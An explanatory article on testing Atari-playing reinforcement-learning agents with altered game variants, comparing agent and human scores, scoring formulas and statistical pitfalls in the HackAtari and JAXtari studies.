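Enemies are often the source of a game's points, as the monkeys are in Kangaroo, so removing them to make the game easier is riskier than it looks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. When Blüml and colleagues removed the enemies, the average human score rose from 2,626 to 12,192, while the PPO agent's score fell from 1,836 to 0 and a random agent's fell from 70 to 0.

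The human scores prove that players could still earn points without enemies. In the main text of the 2024 paper, Delfosse and colleagues say that ordinary Seaquest rewards only shooting enemies, but their appendix names saving six divers as the one remaining way to score once the enemies are gone. The appendix must be right, since nobody could score 12,192 in the variant if saving divers earned no points. So the variant still offers points, but the player has to earn them differently, by completing a long task with no reward along the way. An agent that the researchers trained on this variant from the start did not learn to do this either.

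It would be a mistake to conclude from the zero that the PPO agent had disobeyed its reward. According to the game's description, the goal is to retrieve as many divers as possible while dodging and blasting enemies. The score pays for a hit immediately and for the divers only at the end of the errand. Standard training tilts the balance further. As Delfosse and colleagues list it for their own agents, the usual preparation cuts every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so that a large bonus paid in a single step counts no more than one shark. Training also discounts later rewards. At the rate that Blüml and colleagues used, 0.99 per decision, a reward that is 300 decisions away counts for

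0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or a twentieth of the same reward now. An agent that shoots whatever swims past is doing roughly what this signal encourages.

The PPO agent's score of 1,836 was low. C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards for each action, reached about 124,000 on ordinary Seaquest. Agents in the 2024 experiments usually shot enemies until their oxygen ran out, and the PPO agent's score suggests that it did the same. It therefore neither earned most of the reward available nor did what its designer intended, but nothing suggests that it was pursuing a goal that conflicted with the reward. This is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, and the remedy would be a better reward or more exploration during training.

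C51 also scored 0 without enemies, which is harder to explain this way. An agent can hardly reach 124,000 without surfacing for air many times, so C51 must have been able to do at least part of the task. Perhaps it used the enemies as a cue for when to surface or where to go. Or perhaps its network performed badly because an empty sea was unlike anything it had been trained on. We can't tell these explanations apart with this variant, because it removes both the reward for the agent's main habit and most of the moving objects on the screen.

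Making the enemies harmless would keep the points available, but an agent that only shoots would then pass. To test whether the agent pursues the intended goal, it may be better to skip the variant and count how many divers the agent rescues in the ordinary game. In Kangaroo, the evaluator can likewise count how often the agent reaches the joey. A low count would not be surprising, because Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys in that game brings 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the manual.

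### Unfamiliar scenes and double changes

An empty sea is an extreme case of a scene the agent may never have seen in training. Delfosse and colleagues point out that changing a game's dynamics, unlike recolouring it, introduces no new pixel values. But familiar objects can still form an unfamiliar scene, as when Pong's opponent stands still.

An evaluator can check how unfamiliar a variant's scenes are by looking for similar ones in recordings of the agent's ordinary play, such as brief stretches of Seaquest with no enemy in view, or moments in Pong when the opponent is far out of line with an approaching ball. If the recordings contain such scenes, the agent's behaviour in them is evidence of what it learned, and unfamiliar inputs can't explain it. If they don't, the variant puts the agent in entirely new situations, and the evaluator should interpret a drop in score more cautiously.

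A second variant can serve as a control if it looks unfamiliar but leaves the shortcut intact. For Pong, JAXtari can shift the opponent's paddle sideways. The screen then looks different from anything in training, but the paddle still rises and falls with the ball, so an agent that relies on following it can still do so. If an agent copes with the shifted opponent but fails against the motionless one, the unfamiliar screen is a poor explanation for the failure. If it fails against both, the evaluator has learned little about the shortcut.

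Some variants also make two changes but are presented as making one. Besides the Bank Heist variant described earlier, this is true of a version of Freeway in which Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars and also moved some of them to set positions. There was good reason to move them, because the chicken can only go up and down, and a car stopped in its path would block it for good. But the positions greatly affected the scores. The PPO agent scored 31 on ordinary Freeway and about 8 on this version, but 39 on another version with the cars stopped at the edge. IMPALA, a method that learns from many copies of the game at once, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 33 on ordinary Freeway, 35 on the first version and 11 with the cars at the edge. The edge version shows that the PPO agent doesn't need moving traffic to cross a road, though anyone who had seen only the first version would have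 concluded that it does.

In Frostbite, the player jumps between rows of drifting ice. The "easy" variant stops the ice and lines it up, and the PPO agent's score fell from 301 to 9. JAXtari has separate switches for these two changes, so we can compare four versions: the ordinary game, still ice, aligned ice, and both together. A drop with still ice alone would suggest that the agent depends on the ice's movement, while a drop with aligned ice alone would suggest that it depends on the ice's positions. If the agent coped with each change separately but failed with both, neither explanation would be enough.

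Even in JAXtari, a single name may cover several changes. Its "chickens" variant of Kangaroo turns the monkeys into chickens and also stops them throwing coconuts. An example in the JAXtari documentation replaces coconuts with fireballs and also makes them slightly larger. The same name can also mean different things in different collections. In HackAtari, "stop_all_cars" is the variant with repositioned cars, while in JAXtari it makes cars stop at random with a probability of 0.4.

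### Variants that developers can train for

A variant works as a test only if agents have not been trained for it. Blüml and colleagues warn that as HackAtari becomes popular, agents may fit its particular changes, making it less useful for diagnosis. For example, a developer could add the motionless opponent to the training games, and the next agent would probably handle it. Its success would not show whether it had learned to watch the ball in general, or to do so only when the opponent stands still and follow the paddle the rest of the time.

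JAXtari makes it more tempting to train on variants, because an agent can play 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues recommend varying the games' dynamics and appearance during training to discourage shortcuts. This is sensible advice for building better agents, but a variant used in training is no longer a zero-shot test for the resulting agent.

An agent can also be fitted to the variants without training on them. If a developer tries twenty designs, tests them all on the same published variants and keeps the best one, they have selected for those variants, even if each design trained only on the original game. Blüml and colleagues are fairly optimistic that an agent that learns only on the original task and then solves enough variations of it is likely to be pursuing the intended objective. This seems reasonable as long as nobody used those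 variations to choose the agent.

They argue for testing on held-out variations, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. The held-out set should differ in kind from the public one. For example, a blue boxer adds little as a test if developers have already seen a red one. For Pong, an evaluator could let developers work with the motionless opponent and hold back one that moves at random, which breaks the same shortcut in a different way. Since both variations are already public, a private one would be more secure, and writing it takes only a few lines of code in JAXtari.

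### A checklist before testing

An evaluator should be able to complete every item below before any agent plays the variant.

1. Write down the suspected shortcut, the intended cue, and a situation in which they call for different actions.
2. Record some play on the variant and confirm that the shortcut and the intended cue really do come apart. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle should no longer match while the ball approaches the agent.
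3. Confirm that the controls and the goal are the same, and list every source of points. For each one that the change removes, note how a player could still score.
4. Look at the variant in the form the agent receives, whether that is small grey frames or a list of objects. HackAtari's "hidden_enemy" variant of Pong, for example, only deletes the opponent from the object list, so an agent that reads the screen still sees it.
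5. Separate combined changes and build a version with each change alone.
6. Search recordings of ordinary play for scenes like those in the variant, and note how rare they are.
7. Build a control variant that looks about as unusual but leaves the shortcut working.
8. Have people who know the original game play the variant, to check that it is easier or at least no harder.
9. Save the exact code and version of the variant, since its name may mean something else in another collection.
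10. Write down which results would count for the shortcut and which would count against it.
11. Set aside some variants, including at least one different kind of change, and keep them from anyone who trains or selects the agents.

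## Checking with human players that the new version is easier

The designer of an altered game can misjudge whether it is easier, just as test designers can misjudge how people will answer their questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine existing tests of AI systems, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. Each question had one answer marked as correct, but people agreed with it only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test about supportive remarks, they agreed 45% of the time, which is less than the 50% expected from guessing.

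Blüml and colleagues therefore asked people to play 15 of their altered Atari games. Their argument from easier tasks depends on this evidence.

### The 2025 study

The researchers recruited 160 English speakers through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person played one game and one variant of it, in three phases:

1. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes.
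2. They played the original for another 15 minutes, and the researchers recorded their scores.
3. They played the variant for 15 minutes, and the researchers again recorded their scores.

Everyone received £7 and could earn a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores in both recorded phases. This was sensible, because a bonus for improvement would have rewarded people for playing the original version badly.

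The researchers then removed anyone who had not finished, had clearly stopped playing or had reported technical trouble. This left 128 people, though the main text has 134 at one point. Either figure means about nine players per game. The researchers averaged the middle half of each player's scores, so that one very good or bad round had little effect, and then averaged across players. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

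| Game | Change in the variant | Original | Variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Player becomes Obelix | 1,358 (458 to 2,462) | 20,384 (4,624 to 39,712) | Clear rise |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 110 (88 to 129) | 192 (157 to 220) | Clear rise |
| Freeway | Stopped cars | 17.7 (12 to 22) | 35.8 (32 to 39) | Clear rise |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 (200 to 791) | 2,431 (1,616 to 3,414) | Clear rise |
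| River Raid | Restricted shooting | 2,407 (1,428 to 3,584) | 13,223 (8,391 to 18,407) | Clear rise |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 (331 to 5,397) | 12,192 (6,836 to 17,288) | Clear rise |
| Amidar | Player becomes a paint roller | 115 (46 to 220) | 360 (52 to 930) | Rise, intervals overlap |
| Boxing | Red boxer for the player | −2.8 (−5 to 0) | −0.9 (−7 to 6) | Rise, intervals overlap |
| Breakout | Red paddle and ball | 8.4 (3 to 14) | 10.3 (4 to 19) | Rise, intervals overlap |
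| Frostbite | Still, aligned ice | 1,373 (167 to 2,834) | 7,540 (1,369 to 15,306) | Rise, intervals overlap |
| Pong | Opponent stands still at times | −15.2 (−18 to −10) | −12.2 (−17 to −6) | Rise, intervals overlap |
| Space Invaders | Shields three pixels over | 238 (148 to 338) | 287 (175 to 436) | Rise, intervals overlap |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 (846 to 5,056) | 2,937 (1,200 to 5,197) | Rise, intervals overlap |
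| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 (98 to 506) | 242 (72 to 470) | Fall, intervals overlap |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 (518 to 1,492) | 674 (305 to 1,206) | Fall, intervals overlap |

Human players' average scores fell on the Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man variants, so these two don't meet the definition of a simplification, although Blüml and colleagues conclude that all 15 variants are simplifications. A drop in an agent's score on either of the two could reflect added difficulty.

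The researchers suggest that human scores may have fallen in Ms. Pac-Man because players were tired, or because they had learned a safe path through the first maze that didn't help in the second. If they had learned such a path, people can pick up the same habit that researchers suspect in the agents. The human average fell by about a third, while the score of the agent trained with PPO fell by 95%, from 7,225 to 357. People evidently coped better with the new maze than the agent did, but this doesn't show that the maze is easier.

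### What the intervals can support

In six variants, the average rose enough that the two intervals don't overlap. In the other seven with a higher average, the improvement could be due to which nine people happened to play. This includes Frostbite, where the intervals overlap even though the average rose more than fivefold. The data show no improvement in Boxing.

Overlapping intervals don't show that nothing improved, either. The same people played both versions, so an evaluator can calculate each player's change and put an interval around the average change. Suppose scores vary equally on the two versions, with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between a player's two scores is *r*. The variance of the change is then

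2σ²(1 − *r*).

If players who score well on one version also score well on the other, so that *r* is 0.8, the interval for the change is less than half as wide as it would be if the two scores were unrelated. Adding players also narrows the interval, but halving it takes about four times as many people, or roughly 35 per game.

Some changes, such as making a boxer red or shifting a shield, are unlikely to raise human scores, so the evaluator only needs to show that people don't do much worse. The usual method is to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 10% of the original score, and then check that the confidence interval for the average change excludes a loss that large. Finding "no significant difference" with nine players isn't enough, because a test with so few people could easily miss a real loss.

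In the ordinary version of Boxing, an agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 1.5 points, slightly more than the human players did. The players had not yet learned to box, so they had no skill for the red boxer to disrupt, and their steady score is very weak evidence that the change is harmless. The Space Invaders evidence is only a little stronger, since people averaged 238 points and random play averaged 138.

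### When a higher score does not mean an easier game

Even a clear rise in human scores can come from the scoring rather than from an easier game. In Asterix, where the player collects objects and avoids lyres, random play earned 219 points in the ordinary game and 2,063 in the Obelix variant, which suggests that the same play earns about nine times as many points in the variant. Dividing the human score on the variant by that ratio gives about 2,160, with an interval from roughly 490 to 4,210. This is still higher than the human score of 1,358 on the ordinary game, but the intervals now overlap.

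River Raid, in which the player flies a jet along a river, raises a similar doubt. In its variant, the player can shoot only unavoidable obstacles and earns points by dodging enemies. The human average rose more than fivefold, while the score for random play fell from 1,534 to 520. The variant seems to reward a different way of playing, so comparing total scores doesn't show how much easier it is to fly the jet. The Kangaroo and Seaquest variants also remove the agents' main source of points.

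Freeway is the most convincing case because each crossing earns one point in both versions, random play earns almost nothing in either, and stopped cars make crossing easier. For the other games, an evaluator should record something besides points, such as lives lost, divers rescued or the time taken to reach the joey. If people also do better on those measures, a change in scoring can't fully explain their higher scores.

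### Practice and fatigue

Everyone in the study played the original first and had already played for 25 to 30 minutes when they reached the variant, so some of the rise in scores may have come from practice. In Freeway, people averaged 35.8 with the cars stopped, while the professional tester whose scores Blüml and colleagues use as a reference averaged 29.6 in ordinary traffic. Practice is unlikely to account for that result, because an extra quarter of an hour would hardly be enough for a beginner to overtake a professional. But in Kangaroo, Seaquest and River Raid, people's scores on the variant were still below the professional's scores on the original, so this comparison can't rule out practice.

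Fatigue has the opposite effect. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a set of principles for comparing people with algorithms, notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, and therefore treats fatigue as a difference that researchers have to plan for. In Ms. Pac-Man, most players' scores had already dropped slightly between the practice phase and the first recorded phase, before they saw the new maze. Boredom may also matter. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a comparison of college students with language-model agents in unfamiliar games, found that some people tested their ideas less or stopped testing them in later rounds of one game.

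The standard remedy is to counterbalance the order, so that half the players start with the original and half with the variant. Let *v* be the effect of the variant on the score and *p* the effect of playing second, from practice or fatigue. Between phases, scores change by *v* + *p* for players who start with the original and by *p* − *v* for players who start with the variant. Half the difference between these two changes is *v*. For example, if the first group gains 18 points and the second loses 10, the variant adds 14 points and playing second adds 4.

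This calculation assumes that practice on either version helps equally with the other. That may be wrong in Freeway, where someone who has just walked past parked cars has learned little about dodging moving ones. A third group that plays the original twice avoids the problem, because its change between phases measures *p* directly. Subtracting *p* from the change in the group that moves from the original to the variant gives the variant's effect. All three groups should practise on the original first, so that they know the game on which the agents trained.

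People who give up can also distort the result. Blüml and colleagues excluded 32 of the 160 people. If some of those 32 stopped playing because the variant was frustrating, excluding them made the variant look easier than it was. The evaluator should report how many people dropped out of each version and when.

### Beginners and highly trained agents

The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second, while the human players had practised for less than half an hour. In ordinary Boxing, where the highest possible score is 100, the PPO agent scored 99, so its score could hardly rise. The human players scored −2.8 and could gain more than 100 points.

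More training may also make a player rely more on the details of one version. Someone who has played Ms. Pac-Man for 900 hours probably knows the first maze by heart and might lose far more points in a new one than a beginner would. The study can't show whether people who had practised as much as the agents would keep their scores in the new version.

Blüml and colleagues deliberately avoided professional gamers, who might be good at any video game from the start and so reveal little about how people adapt. That is a fair reason to exclude all-round experts, but an evaluator could recruit people who are very good at one game and have never seen the variant. If skilled Boxing players scored 90 in the ordinary game and still scored 90 with a red boxer, the colour change would clearly do no harm to people who already know how to play.

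Finding such people takes some care. In *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, Madan (2020) notes that an influential set of human Atari scores seems to come from a single professional tester, who was probably not an expert in any of the games. The tester scored 3,035 in Kangaroo, the same figure Blüml and colleagues list for an expert, but the record Madan cites is 47,800.

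When skilled players are hard to find, Madan suggests letting people slow the game down and time their button presses frame by frame. This removes much of the agents' advantage in speed and precision while leaving the strategy to the player. It would suit Boxing and Breakout, where beginners mostly lack speed. Players should get the same help on both versions, because otherwise the help itself could raise their scores on the variant.

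### What the players knew

The consent form describes the study as an investigation of how people respond to "unknown changes" in Atari games. But the sample information page for Freeway, which Blüml and colleagues say people saw before playing, includes the line "All cars are stopped." At the end, the researchers asked players to identify the change. If everyone saw a page like the sample, they had already been told the change, and the final question tested whether they remembered it. It is unclear from the published account whether players of all 15 games had the same information.

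Unlike the agents, the human players were told about the change. This probably made little difference in Freeway, since anyone can see that the cars aren't moving. It could matter more in Seaquest, where a player who knows that the enemies are gone for good can start looking for divers at once, while an uninformed player might wait for the sharks to appear.

The evaluator should give human players only the information that the agent has, by starting the variant without announcing the change. The evaluator could also tell a second group about the change. If only the informed group does well, the variant is easy for people who have been given an explanation, but it doesn't yet count as an easy zero-shot test.

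The sample page also explains the goal of the game and how to score, whereas the agents had to infer the goal from rewards. Telling people the goal is fair if the aim is to measure how hard the variant is for a player with the right goal. But the results wouldn't show that people learn goals better than agents do, because the people didn't have to learn it.

### Are people the right yardstick?

Even a study without any of these flaws would measure difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for an agent. Dubey and colleagues showed that the two can differ greatly. In their larger platform game, the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door without being told to. They made several versions of the game with the same underlying structure and the same shortest path to the door, and gave each version to a separate group of 120 people.

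People took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original game. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of objects, the average rose to 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. When misleading pictures replaced the originals, such as ice creams in place of spikes, the average was 6.1 minutes. Adding decoy blocks all along the platforms raised the average to 7.7 minutes.

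Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, because the large one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, adding decoys or disguising the platforms did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. It slowed down only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to the agent's type of neural network, which is built to treat similar image patches similarly. A person would rank these versions from easy to very hard, but most were about equally difficult for the agent.

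In a follow-up paper, *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues report that an agent solved one unchanging game faster when it received only its own location instead of a picture. People also solved a game faster with nearly everything hidden than with visuals that prevented them from using what they already knew. Hiding an object and disguising it can therefore affect a player differently, so an evaluator planning one shouldn't rely on human results for the other.

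Human scores can also understate how well a player could do in a game. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. If a variant added hidden rewards like these, human scores might make it look no easier, even though a player without that assumption could do much better.

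*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the distinction between competence and performance to suggest how to make such comparisons fairer. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. They may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Firestone recommends giving machines the limits people have, giving people the limits machines have, or giving each a task suited to it.

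For the Atari variants, limiting the human players is the easiest of these. The evaluator could show them the same small grey frames that the agents receive and count only their first round on the variant, before they have much chance to adjust. The people in the 2025 study had 15 minutes to adjust, while the agents couldn't adjust at all. Because the researchers logged every action and reward, they could check the first rounds without recruiting anyone new.

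Giving the agent the same 15 minutes of practice would not make the comparison fair. At 60 frames a second, that is 54,000 frames, while the training methods normally use millions. The agent would probably still fail, but slow learning could explain the failure as easily as a wrong policy could.

The choice of task can also favour one side. Firestone describes an experiment in which people recognized objects from small pieces of a photograph until the pieces shrank past a certain size, when their accuracy suddenly collapsed. Image-recognition networks seemed fundamentally different because their accuracy fell gradually, but the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When another team chose pieces to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy also fell suddenly. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) likewise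 warns that a human point of reference can bias how researchers interpret results. Selecting variants because people find them easy carries the same risk.

A gap between people and machines may be real rather than an artefact of the test. Firestone gives the example of a chimpanzee that researchers taught sign language because its vocal tract might have kept it from speaking. It learned some signs but never the grammar, so its difficulty was not just in producing sounds. Replacing an agent's perception similarly tests whether its difficulty is only in perception.

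Human players are still the right test of whether the change made the game harder for someone who understands it. If people who know the original do at least as well on the variant, the change has not made the game harder for such players. Training a fresh agent, as described earlier, is a better check on whether a network can handle the variant.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 of the more than 200 available variants, but people have so far played only 15 of those 32. The human results apply only to the versions people played, so the variants in JAXtari, whose games Delfosse and colleagues rewrote from scratch, need their own human tests.

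## Measuring the drop and reading the results

Losing 33 points is a disaster in Pong and hardly noticeable in Seaquest, so raw drops mean little across games. Blüml and colleagues therefore convert each drop into a performance change, which measures the agent's lead over random play. The calculation needs the agent's score on the original task, *O*, and on the variant, *V*. It also needs the random baselines *R*ₒ and *R*ᵥ, which are the scores of an agent that presses buttons at random on each version:

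performance change = ((*V* − *R*ᵥ) − (*O* − *R*ₒ)) / |*O* − *R*ₒ|

A result of 0% means the agent kept its lead over random play, −100% means it lost the whole lead, and +100% means the lead doubled. The vertical bars keep the denominator positive, so an improvement still gives a positive result for an agent that started below random play.

The variant needs its own baseline because a change to the game can raise or lower every player's score. One Bowling variant leaves only the top two pins standing. Random play averages 90 on it, so the PPO agent did worse than random even though its score rose from 67 to 80.

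### Pong by hand

In Pong, a player's score is the points it wins minus the points it loses, from −21 to 21. Random play scores −20.62 both on the ordinary game and on the variant with the motionless opponent. PPO fell from 18 to −15, so its performance change is

((−15 + 20.62) − (18 + 20.62)) / (18 + 20.62) = −33 / 38.62 ≈ −85%.

| Player | Original | Variant | Lead over random play, original | Change in points | Performance change |
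|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 38.62 | −33 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 29.62 | −3 | −10% |
| People | −15.19 | −12.2 | 5.43 | +2.99 | +55% |

IMPALA lost three points and people gained three. That is a 10% change for IMPALA and a 55% change for people, because people started with a much smaller lead over random play.

The percentages also don't measure who plays Pong better. PPO's score collapsed on the variant, but only to about what the human beginners had scored on the ordinary game. The variant didn't hurt the beginners' scores, but they still lost heavily, while IMPALA beat the opponent even after its drop.

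Score ceilings, like the one PPO had nearly reached in ordinary Boxing, distort the comparison further. In Pong, PPO could have gained at most 3 points on the variant (+8%), while people could have gained 36 (more than +660%). For an agent near the maximum score, the only fair question is whether it held its score.

A large percentage drop can be a small loss if the agent never learned much. In ordinary Frostbite, PPO scored 301 and DQN scored 5,431, compared with 71 for random play and 4,335 for a professional tester. When the ice was stationary and lined up, PPO's performance change was −99% and DQN's was −96%. DQN lost a real skill, but PPO may have earned the roughly 290 points it lost by hopping around near the start.

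The formula is unreliable when the original score is close to random play, because it then divides by a number near zero. In Boxing, where the human players scored below random play on both versions, a gain of about two points becomes +53%. An evaluator should set a minimum lead over random play in advance and leave out any player who doesn't reach it.

### When subtracting the baseline isn't enough

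Subtracting random play removes points that anyone would get. It doesn't correct for a change in what each success is worth. Suppose that a variant multiplies every reward by *k* and alters nothing else, and that the agent plays exactly as before. Its score and the random baseline both grow by a factor of *k*, so its performance change is

(*k*(*O* − *R*ₒ) − (*O* − *R*ₒ)) / (*O* − *R*ₒ) = *k* − 1.

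An agent with no change in its play would then appear to have improved enormously.

Something close to this happens in Asterix, where random play earns about 9.4 times as many points when the player becomes Obelix. At that ratio, unchanged play would score about +840%. One of the six algorithms, i-DQN, went from 4,017 to 6,269 points, and the formula gives this a small improvement of +11%. Dividing its lead over random play on the variant by 9.4 before comparing gives about −88%. The same adjustment takes PPO from −58% to about −96%, and people from +1,509% to about +71%.

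The adjusted figures are rough, since a random agent might also survive longer or meet more objects as Obelix. But they still show that i-DQN's result is not evidence that it coped with the change.

A wrong baseline also distorts the results. For ordinary Bowling, Blüml and colleagues list a random score of 63.12, with an interval from 54 to 65. An older published figure is 23.1, and random play scores 24.25 on a variant that only shifts the player sideways. The listed score and interval match PPO's result on that variant, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. A baseline of 63.12 makes people appear to improve by 118% when only the top pins remain, compared with 17% for a baseline of 23.1.

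### Averages, intervals and training seeds

Blüml and colleagues summarize an agent's rounds, like each person's, with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

To calculate a 95% bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean, a program draws scores at random from the recorded ones, putting each back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the interquartile mean of that set, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. When the data cover several games, a stratified bootstrap draws separately within each game so that every new set has the same mix of games.

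An interval like this can be narrow and still mislead if all the rounds come from a few trained agents. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Changing the training seed produces a different agent, perhaps one that learned a different rule, because the network has different starting values and experiences. Changing the evaluation seed only gives the same agent a different round to play.

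If *S* agents each play *E* rounds, the variance of their average score is

σₐ²/*S* + σᵣ²/(*S* × *E*),

where σₐ is the spread between agents and σᵣ is the spread between one agent's rounds. Extra rounds shrink only the second part. Suppose both spreads are 20 points. Three agents playing ten rounds each give a standard error of about 12 points. Raising that to a thousand rounds each lowers the error only to about 11.5, while ten agents playing three rounds each bring it down to 7.3 with no more rounds than before.

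The interquartile mean can hide the complete collapse of one agent. Suppose three agents all score 100 on the original task, where random play scores 0. On the variant, two still score 100 in all ten rounds, but the third, which learned a shortcut, scores 0 in all ten. Discarding the seven lowest and seven highest of the 30 scores leaves three zeros and thirteen hundreds, which average 81, a drop of only 19%. Listing one score per trained agent would reveal the collapse.

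Blüml and colleagues used three seeds and ten rounds per seed. They trained PPO three times for each game but took most of the other agents from public collections. They call the seeds "evaluation seeds" in one place and describe three separately trained agents in another, so it is unclear how many different agents some of the intervals are based on. This hardly matters for drops of 90% or more, but a result like IMPALA's −10% in Pong could look quite different in another training run.

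### What happened to the agents that read the screen

The 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms on 17 games and 32 variants. The six were DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. All had agents for every game except C51, which had agents for 12. Averaged over games, all six did markedly worse on the variants.

They report that even IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Average human scores also fell on two of those ten, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The table covers the other 13 of the 15 games, with performance changes calculated from the published averages. A dash means no agent was available, and the Bowling row uses the doubtful baseline.

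| Game | PPO | DQN | M-DQN | i-DQN | C51 | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −74% | −92% | −89% | −21% | – | −83% | +218% |
| Asterix | −58% | −82% | −48% | +11% | +957% | +7,064% | +1,509% |
| Bowling | −369% | −70% | +402% | −205% | −210% | −57% | +118% |
| Boxing | −102% | −103% | −103% | −103% | −111% | −104% | +53% |
| Breakout | −99% | −98% | −95% | −97% | −97% | −75% | +32% |
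| Freeway | −77% | −102% | −100% | −102% | −102% | +4% | +99% |
| Frostbite | −99% | −96% | −100% | −100% | −100% | −104% | +479% |
| Kangaroo | −100% | −100% | −99% | −100% | −100% | −100% | +429% |
| Pong | −85% | −86% | −89% | −93% | −70% | −10% | +55% |
| River Raid | −97% | −98% | −95% | −89% | – | −93% | +1,355% |
| Seaquest | −100% | −95% | −92% | −82% | −100% | −100% | +377% |
| Space Invaders | −19% | −91% | −89% | −70% | – | −29% | +61% |
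| Star Gunner | −47% | −14% | −7% | −83% | −23% | +3% | +30% |

The agents' performance fell in 69 of the 75 cases, and by more than half in 60 of them. So the main finding holds even without the two variants that people found harder.

Some of the 13 are still poor tests. Kangaroo, Seaquest and River Raid remove much of what the agents earned points from, Asterix changes the scale, and Bowling has the baseline problem. Without those five, the agents lost more than half their score in 36 of 46 cases, nearly the same share as before. Amidar, Boxing and Breakout mainly change what objects look like, which can confuse a network that has learned good rules. Without those three as well, the count is 20 of 29.

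That last figure is the most useful for judging whether agents learned wrong policies, and it is still high. But it rests on five games, two of which (Freeway and Frostbite) combine two changes in one variant. IMPALA lost more than half its score on only one of the five, Frostbite, which it had barely learned to play. The four DQN relatives and PPO usually show large drops on easier games, but IMPALA shows few once the doubtful variants are excluded.

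It isn't clear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest at one point that its network matters more than its training algorithm, but later credit features of the training. Their inconsistent description of PPO makes this hard to settle. According to the main text, PPO used the same small network as the DQN agents, but according to the appendix, it used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain why PPO collapsed in Pong and IMPALA didn't. They also had to test IMPALA with different software from the other agents, which may have contributed to the difference.

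IMPALA's average on the variants also stays above that of the professional testers despite its large losses, because its original scores were so high in some games. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, it lost three quarters of its performance and still scored 76, against the tester's 30.5. An agent can therefore far outscore a person on a changed game even when the change has greatly reduced its own score.

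### Agents that improved

Agents sometimes do gain from an easier game, so not every change breaks them. The clearest example is Star Gunner, a shooting game. In a variant called "static flyers", which holds the flying enemies still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 points to 878,106, a performance change of +428%. DQN improved by 300%, M-DQN by 204% and i-DQN by 25%. These agents scored more because the targets were easier to hit. A change in the scoring is unlikely to explain the gains, since random play scored slightly less than on the ordinary game.

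On the same variant, PPO's score fell by 87% and C51's by 22%. Nobody has tested people on it, but four agents that never trained with motionless enemies did better on it than on the original, which is decent evidence that the variant is easier. PPO's failure therefore looks like a fault in what it learned, but these results don't show whether it relied on the enemies' movement or just couldn't recognize them when they stopped.

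*Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Piccoli, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent reading the screen can keep most of its score in the Pong test. The agent saw the game through several vision networks that were trained on recorded frames and then frozen. Only the parts that combined the networks' outputs and chose actions learned from reward. The agent scored 21 on the ordinary game and 13.56 with the motionless opponent, a performance change of about −18%. A standard PPO agent scored −12.6 with the motionless opponent.

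In Breakout, they changed the colours of the paddle and the bricks, and report that their agent scored more than three times as high as the standard one, about 45 points against 13. On ordinary Breakout, their agent had scored roughly 345 and the standard one 404. The performance changes are therefore about −87% and −97%, so both agents collapsed. Comparing only the variant scores would have made this look like a success.

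### The 2026 results and mixed averages

Delfosse and colleagues used the same formula for their 15 JAXtari games, where most scores fell and improvements were rare. They trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, with three seeds per game, and played each agent ten times on every variant. They report interquartile means with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals.

This is useful confirmation because the games' code is new, so the drops can't be a side effect of editing an old console's memory. It is a weaker measure of how much skill the agents lost, because they trained for ten million steps (40 million frames), a fifth of the training in the 2025 study, and the 15 games include Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO seldom finds any reward. If an agent scores about the same as random play on the original task, the change in its performance is not meaningful.

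The ten rounds may also closely resemble one another. In the 2025 study, the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step, which made every round different. Delfosse and colleagues turned this repetition off and had each agent always choose the action it rated best. The remaining variety comes from the random start of each round and chance events in the game, which is another reason to look at the three agents separately.

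They also average the size of each change, ignoring its direction, and interpret the result, which stays well above zero, as a sign of consistent collapse. This average can't show a collapse, because gains raise it as much as losses do. If an agent gains 50% on one variant and loses 50% on another, the average size is 50% although its average performance hasn't changed. Even random variation between rounds pushes the average above zero. The signed results do support their conclusion.

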